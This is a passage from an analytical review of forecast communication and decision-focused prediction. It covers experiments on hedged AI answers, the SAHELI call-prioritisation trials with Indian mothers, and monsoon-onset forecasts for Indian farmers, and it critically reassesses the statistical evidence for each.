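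Evidence on whether hedged answers help people decide better is mixed. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, without making them more accurate. In 2024, Kim, Liao and colleagues found a benefit among 404 people who answered medical questions. When the system began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and were right more often, mainly because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Hedging can help only if it leads people to reject wrong answers more often than right ones, so it should appear mainly where the model is likely to be wrong.

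The effect of showing uncertainty also depends on the level of detail. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marks on individual words or parts of words, marks on the relations an answer asserts, and a single rating for the whole answer. Marking words made people agree with the AI more, apparently without making them better at spotting errors. Marking relations led them to click fewer links and search the web less. They seem to have treated the marks as a substitute for checking, which is dangerous if the model assigns high confidence to a false claim.

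Explaining an AI's uncertainty may add little. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people, who were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain. An explanation of the AI's uncertainty did not change their confidence or how much they said they relied on the AI, compared with an explanation of its verdict or no explanation.

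A model whose stated confidence is calibrated may still not help its readers decide. Band and colleagues were right to make the reader's forecast the target, but the next step is to test such models on real readers who have something at stake.

### Formats for different decisions

The evidence supports different formats for different decisions, and is stronger for some than for others.

| Decision | Format to prefer | Evidence |
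|---|---|---|
| Whether to protect against one event | The event's chance, as a percentage or frequency | LeClerc's salting experiments |
| When to act or how much to order | Quantile dotplot or cumulative curve | Fernandes and colleagues' bus experiment |
| Which label fits a hard case | A short prediction set | Cresswell and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| Which label fits an easy case | The likeliest label with its probability | Zhang and colleagues |
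| How far to trust a published statistic | The figure with a numerical range | Van der Bles and colleagues; Kerr and colleagues |
| Whether to accept a language model's answer | None is well established | Conflicting experiments from 2024 to 2026 |

For urgent warnings, a forecaster might give both the probability and a recommendation. In LeClerc's third experiment, with 178 people, players who saw both had an expected cost of $1,034 a day when the probability was a percentage and $1,054 when it was a frequency, compared with $1,121 for players who saw only temperatures. LeClerc concludes that the combination keeps the advantages of each. But no group saw probabilities alone, and players who saw both still left the roads unsalted in more than half of the cases where a small risk justified salting, so the recommendation may have added little.

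In most of these experiments, students or online volunteers played for small sums, so they had less reason to think hard about a forecast than a farmer deciding when to plant before the monsoon.

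## What field trials show

In two Indian programmes, researchers built forecasts for real decisions and measured the results. A charity used predictions of women's behaviour to decide which of them its health workers should phone, and farmers used monsoon forecasts to decide how much to plant. The researchers designed the two sets of forecasts in nearly opposite ways because the charity is a single planner with a known objective, while the farmers have many different objectives that no forecaster can observe.

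### Choosing which mothers to call

ARMMAN, an Indian charity, sends recorded health messages by phone each week to women during pregnancy and the first year after birth. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line. Many lose interest, and 22% drop out within three months. A call from a health worker can encourage a woman to keep listening, but there are far too few workers to call everyone. In April 2022 ARMMAN began using a system called SAHELI to choose whom to call each week. It has served more than 350,000 mothers, according to *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a history of the project.

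The planner needs to know how much difference a call would make, because calling the women most likely to stop listening would waste calls on those who would stop even if called. SAHELI counts a woman as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. It needs four probabilities for each woman: her chance of being engaged next week with and without a call, if she is engaged now and if she is not.

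The system uses these probabilities to calculate a priority score for each woman, called the Whittle index. It is the smallest hypothetical subsidy for not calling her that would make not calling as good as calling. Each week the health workers call the women with the highest indices.

A simple case shows what the index measures. Suppose a call raises a woman's chance of listening next week by d, whether or not she is listening now. Let r be the amount by which listening this week raises her chance of listening next week. If later weeks count as much as earlier ones, her index is

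d + dr + dr² + … = d/(1 − r),

which is the number of extra weeks of listening that one call produces. For a woman with d = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the index is 0.4. For another with d = 0.15 and r = 0.7, it is 0.5. The health worker should call the second woman first, although the call has a smaller immediate effect on her, because her habits last longer.

Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so a neural network predicts them from details that women give when they register, such as age, education, income and stage of pregnancy. ARMMAN's partners trained the same network in two ways. Two-stage training adjusts the network to make the listening histories in past data as probable as possible. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2022) describes the decision-focused method. It converts the predictions into indices and the indices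 into a list of calls, then adjusts the network to increase the listening that those calls would have produced, as estimated from records of past calls. A strict list doesn't provide a usable gradient, so during training the method replaces it with a probability that each woman receives a call.

### The trial with 9,000 women

*Case Study*, by Verma, Mate and colleagues, compares the two versions among 9,000 women who enrolled between April and June 2022, divided into three groups of 3,000. Each week for six weeks, health workers called the 300 women whom the decision-focused model ranked highest in one group and the 300 whom the two-stage model ranked highest in another. The third group received no calls. All the women continued to receive the recorded messages.

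The main outcome was the cumulative fall in engagement, which is the sum over the weeks of how many fewer women were engaged than at the start. The group without calls lost 1,765 weeks of listening by this measure. The table shows how much of that loss each model prevented. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the calls had no effect.

| Model | Weeks of listening saved | Reduction in the fall | Weeks saved per woman | p-value |
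|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 181 | 10% | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Decision-focused | 560 | 31% | 0.19 | 0.024 |

The original report measures both counts against the group without calls, so the decision-focused model's lead over the two-stage model is 379. The averages per woman confirm this, because 560 divided by 3,000 is 0.19. The 2026 history is ambiguous about these counts and could be read as giving a lead of 560.

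Verma and colleagues do not report a direct test between the two models on this outcome. One model's result was significant and the other's was not, but that does not establish that the models differ. Judging by the p-values, each average has a standard error of about 0.084 weeks. Since the groups are the same size, the gap of 0.13 weeks between the models is about 1.5 standard errors, giving a p-value of roughly 0.13. The decision-focused model probably did better, but a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

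The reported differences in how women behaved after a call were significant. Women chosen by the decision-focused model listened to each message for about 17 seconds longer in the two weeks after the call than in the two weeks before, while the increase for women chosen by the two-stage model was about 7 seconds. This is weaker evidence, because the models chose different women and the comparison includes no uncalled women. If one model tended to choose women who had just listened unusually little for two weeks, some of them would have listened more afterwards even without a call.

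It is also not entirely clear how the researchers formed the groups. The original report says that they split the women so that the groups had similar backgrounds and starting engagement, but in 2026 Verma and colleagues described the study as a randomised controlled trial.

### Less accurate overall, better at the top

After the trial, Verma and colleagues estimated each woman's true probabilities from her listening during the study and compared them with the predictions.

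| Measure | Two-stage | Decision-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the probabilities, all women | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Average error, women who should have ranked highest | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Share of the model's top-ranked women who belonged there | 22% | 41% |

The decision-focused model was less accurate for the whole group but slightly more accurate for the women who mattered to the decision, and it found nearly twice as many of them. Wilder and colleagues had found the same pattern in simulated advertising and film tasks, but this result came from a working health programme. The true probabilities are uncertain, though, because each woman supplied only a few weeks of data, and women who never received a call supplied no direct evidence of how they would respond to one.

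The theory discussed earlier predicts that training on the decision will do better when the model is misspecified and data are plentiful. SAHELI's model is a simplification, since it assumes that a woman's listening next week depends on whether she listened this week but not on anything earlier, and the network's only inputs are her registration details. The modellers had five weeks of data on 19,000 women, but few of them had received calls, which Verma and colleagues say limited the two-stage model's accuracy. The trial's result is consistent with the theory, but it doesn't reliably show how large the advantage is.

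An earlier seven-week pilot with 23,003 women is a reason not to dismiss the two-stage method. Calls scheduled by a two-stage model reduced the fall in engagement by 32% compared with no calls (p = 0.044), an effect as large as the decision-focused model's in the later trial. The two studies enrolled different women at different times, so their results can't be used to rank the methods, but they show how much the two-stage result can vary.

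In the same pilot, calling women in rotation reduced the fall by 5%, which was not statistically significant. If these calls help only some women, choosing those women is worth more than Perdomo's formula implies.

### From listening to health

More listening is useful only if it improves women's health or their care of their babies. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) studied whether it does, randomly assigning 34,453 women who enrolled in the last three months of 2023 to a group eligible for calls or a control group. The decision-focused model chose about 35% of the active women in the eligible group, and health workers tried to call each of them once. No group had its calls chosen by a two-stage model, so the study can show whether the programme's calls helped but not whether decision-focused training made them more helpful.

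Over the eight weeks after the calls, listening rose by 3.6% in the group that received calls and fell by 8.5% in the control group. Interviewers later asked women 23 questions about health and the programme, without knowing which group each woman was in. Dasgupta and colleagues emphasise three answers from the first two of the three monthly cohorts.

| Answer | Control | Calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
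| Taking iron pills after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Taking calcium pills after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more at birth | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

Dasgupta and colleagues describe all three improvements as significant, but the result for iron misses the usual 5% threshold. With more than 20 questions, about one would pass that threshold by chance even if the calls did nothing. The third cohort showed no significant difference, which they attribute to people in that cohort listening more even without calls.

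The two groups scored differently on the birth weight question because of the weights that mothers reported, since the scoring gave credit for a weight of at least 2.5 kg. The difference could reflect healthier pregnancies or chance. It has been interpreted as a sign that mothers knew more, but this seems doubtful because 99% of mothers in both groups said they knew their baby's weight.

The survey also departs from the random assignment. It included women in the first group only if they had answered the health worker's call, as 3,469 of the 4,495 chosen women did. Dasgupta and colleagues compared them with control women whom the model would have chosen and who had similar Whittle indices. Nobody had called the control women, so that group probably included some who would not have answered. Women who pick up the phone may be more attentive to health advice in ways the index does not capture.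 The study therefore gives encouraging but fragile evidence that the calls changed what mothers did.

### A monsoon forecast in 250 villages

Farmers in much of India must decide how much land to prepare and which crops to grow before they know when the monsoon will arrive. The arrival date matters even when total rainfall is the same. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the state of Telangana, when the monsoon came three weeks late, cotton yields historically fell by 6.9% to 11.5% and rice yields by 2.7% to 4.5%.

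A randomised trial included five farmers from each of 250 villages. Some villages were offered a forecast, some were offered insurance that paid out according to the monsoon, and the rest were offered neither. The trial's registration, Burlig (2025), *The value of forecasts*, specifies that farmers in the first group would be able to buy the forecast. The results therefore measure the effect of offering the forecast, which may be smaller than the effect on the farmers who took it up.

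The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research issued the forecast about 40 days before the monsoon was due. The forecast had been right to within a week in each of the previous ten years and was about 73% accurate in wider tests. An agricultural research organisation that farmers trusted helped deliver it.

Before the forecast, some farmers expected the monsoon up to four weeks earlier than others, and nearly half of this variation was between farmers in the same village. Farmers who expected a late monsoon invested less. After the forecast, farmers' beliefs in the forecast villages were 26% closer to the actual date than farmers' beliefs in the control villages (p = 0.031).

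The forecast that year was for an average monsoon. This was bad news for the third of farmers who had expected the earliest start, because a later monsoon usually means a worse season, and good news for the third who had expected the latest. The next table compares each third with control farmers who had held similar beliefs. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, an earlier summary by Burlig, Jina and colleagues, is the source for the changes in land and spending and gives no p-values. The last column, from the 2025 paper, shows the effect in standard deviations (SD) on an index of farm investment.

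| News in the forecast | Land planted | Farm spending | Investment index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later than expected | −22% | −10% | −0.08 SD (p = 0.256) |
| As expected | −4% | −12% | No effect |
| Earlier than expected | +15% | +34% | +0.31 SD (p = 0.001) |

Farmers who received good news clearly invested more. The fall in the index after bad news could be due to chance, although the 2025 paper finds that these farmers planted substantially less land. The difference between the good-news and bad-news groups is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). If Burlig and colleagues had reported only the average effect on investment, the two responses would have partly cancelled out, and the forecast would have seemed much less effective.

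Farmers who received good news invested more and harvested more, but their farms were not more profitable on average. Many of the villages flooded that July. Among farmers who were not affected by the floods, profits rose after good news and fell after bad news, as Burlig and colleagues had expected. That comparison is less reliable than the main one, because farmers who planted more land may also have been more likely to report flood damage.

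Bad news could lower farm profits without harming farmers, since they could put their money and time into something else. Farmers who got bad news seem to have been more likely to run a business outside farming, but only 14% of the sample had one and the estimate is imprecise. Across all farmers, the forecast raised food consumption per person by 7% (p = 0.040) and a welfare index by 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.048). The welfare gain is about half of what a large irrigation scheme produced in another study, at a far lower cost. The consumption and welfare results are both close to the threshold for significance, so the evidence that farmers changed their plans is stronger than the evidence that they ended up better off.

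Insurance led farmers who expected an early or average monsoon to invest more, but it did not change investment among those who expected a late one. Some of the optimistic farmers therefore expanded in a season when an accurate forecast would have led them to cut back.

The forecast in this trial was a general prediction of a date, not trained on any farmer's profits. Farmers with different beliefs used it in opposite ways, which supports the case for giving many users accurate information and leaving the decision to them. The trial did not include a forecast trained on farming decisions, so it can't show which approach is better.

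The trial also supports the case for forecasting what the decision depends on. India's weather service already issued a skilful forecast of when the monsoon would reach Kerala, at the country's southern tip. But that date has little correlation with when the rains start elsewhere, so the forecast was of little use to a farmer in Telangana.

### Defining the start of the rains

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent local monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) explain the design in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*. They chose to forecast the start of the rains partly because farmers in the Telangana trial had changed their plans in response to such a forecast.

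They defined the start by what sowing requires. If a farmer sows after the first heavy rain and a long dry spell follows, the seedlings may die. The definition therefore has two main parts:

- At least five wet days in a row bring as much rain as a typical five-day wet spell in that place.
- No ten-day period in the next 30 days has less than 5 mm of rain.

In focus groups, farmers said they generally did not consider April or May rain part of the monsoon, so the team counted only rain that fell after the monsoon had officially reached Kerala.

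This definition is more useful than the first day of rain but harder to forecast. To confirm a start 15 days from now, a forecaster must predict rainfall for the next 45 days, which is beyond the range of current weather models.

### Probabilities that include what farmers know

The messages gave probabilities because farmers have different reasons to sow early or wait. A 30% chance of a false start may be too risky for a family that depends entirely on its crop but acceptable to one with an outside income. If the message said only that the rains were not expected in the next two weeks, neither family could apply its own threshold. Aitken and colleagues prove that farmers who receive calibrated probabilities do at least as well on average as those who receive a yes-or-no message based on those probabilities. Others recommend prediction sets for users such as a family that must above all avoid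 losing its crop, but the paper does not compare prediction sets with probabilities.

A calibrated forecast can still leave some farmers worse informed than before. They may adopt the stated probability as their own belief, wrongly assuming that the forecaster has already taken account of everything they know. Aitken and colleagues prove that no farmer loses on average if the forecast is calibrated and includes all the information that farmers believe they share with the forecaster. Like omniprediction, this guarantee covers many users at once.

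The most important thing farmers know is whether the rains have started. The usual baseline, called climatology, is the distribution of starting dates in past years, and it stays the same throughout the season. In one area, the rains start in the week after 26 June in 9% of years. If they have not started by 26 June, a farmer can rule out all the years with an earlier start. That leaves about 21% of years, so the chance of a start in the next week is

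0.09 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 0.42.

Aitken and colleagues call this updated baseline the evolving-expectations model. If the rains came that week, a forecast of 20% would look like an improvement on climatology's 9%, but a farmer who believed it would be worse off than with no forecast. The researchers therefore required every forecast to outperform the evolving-expectations model before anyone sent it to farmers.

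### Choosing and blending the models

AI weather models made it practical to test forecasts over many past seasons. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) compared six of them with a conventional model in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*. They ran a new forecast twice a week from the beginning of May, instead of a few days before each season's known start date, so a model could predict the start far too early or miss it altogether, as it could in real use.

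The evaluation measured false alarms and misses as well as the average error in days, because a farmer who sows much too early can lose the whole crop. In the main monsoon region, most models had an average error about two days smaller than climatology's for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Beyond that, most were no better than climatology. No model was best on every measure in every region.

The choice therefore depended on practical requirements as well as accuracy. Masiwal and colleagues excluded four models:

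- FuXi-S2S, because they could not run it in real time.
- GraphCast, because it had too little skill several weeks ahead.
- FuXi, because in some summers it predicted no start at all, although its average error was competitive.
- GenCast, because it took about 100 times as much computing as the others, which made it impractical to test over enough years.

This left AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and Google's NeuralGCM, neither of which was good enough alone. NeuralGCM's raw probabilities were overconfident, and even after correction it was worse than the evolving-expectations model on some measures at longer lead times.

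Aitken and colleagues combined the two AI models with the evolving-expectations model in a statistical regression. For each of the next four weeks, it estimates

log(probability of a start in that week ÷ probability of a start after week four)

as a weighted sum of the evolving-expectations probabilities (on a log-odds scale), the AI models' rainfall predictions and some products of these. The products allow a predicted wet spell to count for more at a time of year when the rains usually last and for less when a dry spell often follows. The weights also vary with lead time, so the regression can rely more on rainfall predictions for next week and more on past seasons for week four.

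The regression has about 150 weights and the data include only one monsoon a year, so it could easily fit chance patterns in the past. To check this, Aitken and colleagues tested it on each year from 2000 to 2024 after fitting it to the other years. It did better than any fixed average of the models, even one whose weights they chose with hindsight. Its forecasts were also well calibrated, both in those years and in 1965–1978. The table shows how much the blended forecast improved the Brier score.

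| Period and lead time | Compared with | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2024, one week ahead | Climatology | About 25% |
| 2000–2024, one week ahead | Evolving expectations | About 15% |
| 2000–2024, all four weeks | Climatology | 5–10% |
| 2025, all four weeks | Climatology | About 20% |

At one week ahead, much of the gain over climatology comes from knowing that the rains have not yet started. The comparison with evolving expectations therefore better shows what farmers gained. The blended forecast kept some advantage over those expectations up to four weeks ahead in 2000–2024, but only up to three weeks ahead in 1965–1978.

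### The 2025 season

The 2025 monsoon was a hard test of the forecasts, which the team published online as it produced them. The rains reached mainland India on 24 May, eight days early, then stopped advancing for more than two weeks. A farmer who took the early start in the south as a sign of an early season might have sown too soon. Both AI models predicted the pause, and the forecasts sent to farmers included a warning about it.

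The blended forecast was about as accurate as in a typical year, but its improvement over climatology was unusually large because climatology was so inaccurate. Farmers have the most to gain from a forecast in such years, although the 20% figure overstates the gain for those who could see that the rains had not come.

Forecasts went to 28 areas, each about 200 km across. In seven of them, the rains had already started, by the sowing definition, before the first message went out. Aitken and colleagues exclude these late forecasts from the scores because they don't measure the model's accuracy. The scores therefore don't reflect how little value a forecast of the start of the rains had to farmers in those areas.

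The evaluation of the 2025 forecasts measures their accuracy but not how farmers used them. Randomised evidence from Telangana only partly fills this gap, because farmers there received a monsoon forecast about 40 days ahead from an organisation they trusted, early enough to change how much land they prepared. The 2025 forecasts were weekly text messages with probabilities for the next four weeks, which are better suited to choosing a sowing date.

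Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers should judge such programmes by whether farmers change their decisions, not by yields or profits in a single season. Suppose a forecast correctly gives an 80% chance of a flood and the flood doesn't come. A trial that year would record the cost of farmers' precautions but none of the benefit. Including more farmers wouldn't help, because they would all have experienced the same weather. Farmers who dislike risk may also accept a lower average income to protect themselves against a disaster.

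The same reasoning applies to the welfare gain in Telangana, which was measured in one season, when the forecast was right. If the forecast is wrong in about a quarter of years, the average gain over many seasons will probably be smaller.

Changed decisions are easier to measure than profits, but they are evidence of a benefit only if the forecast is calibrated and farmers understand it. Farmers can also change their decisions because they misread a 30% chance of a false start as a 30% chance of rain. In the salting experiments, players often misjudged when a small risk justified action, even when they were given the probability. A trial of the text messages would therefore need to check how farmers interpreted the probabilities as well as what they planted.
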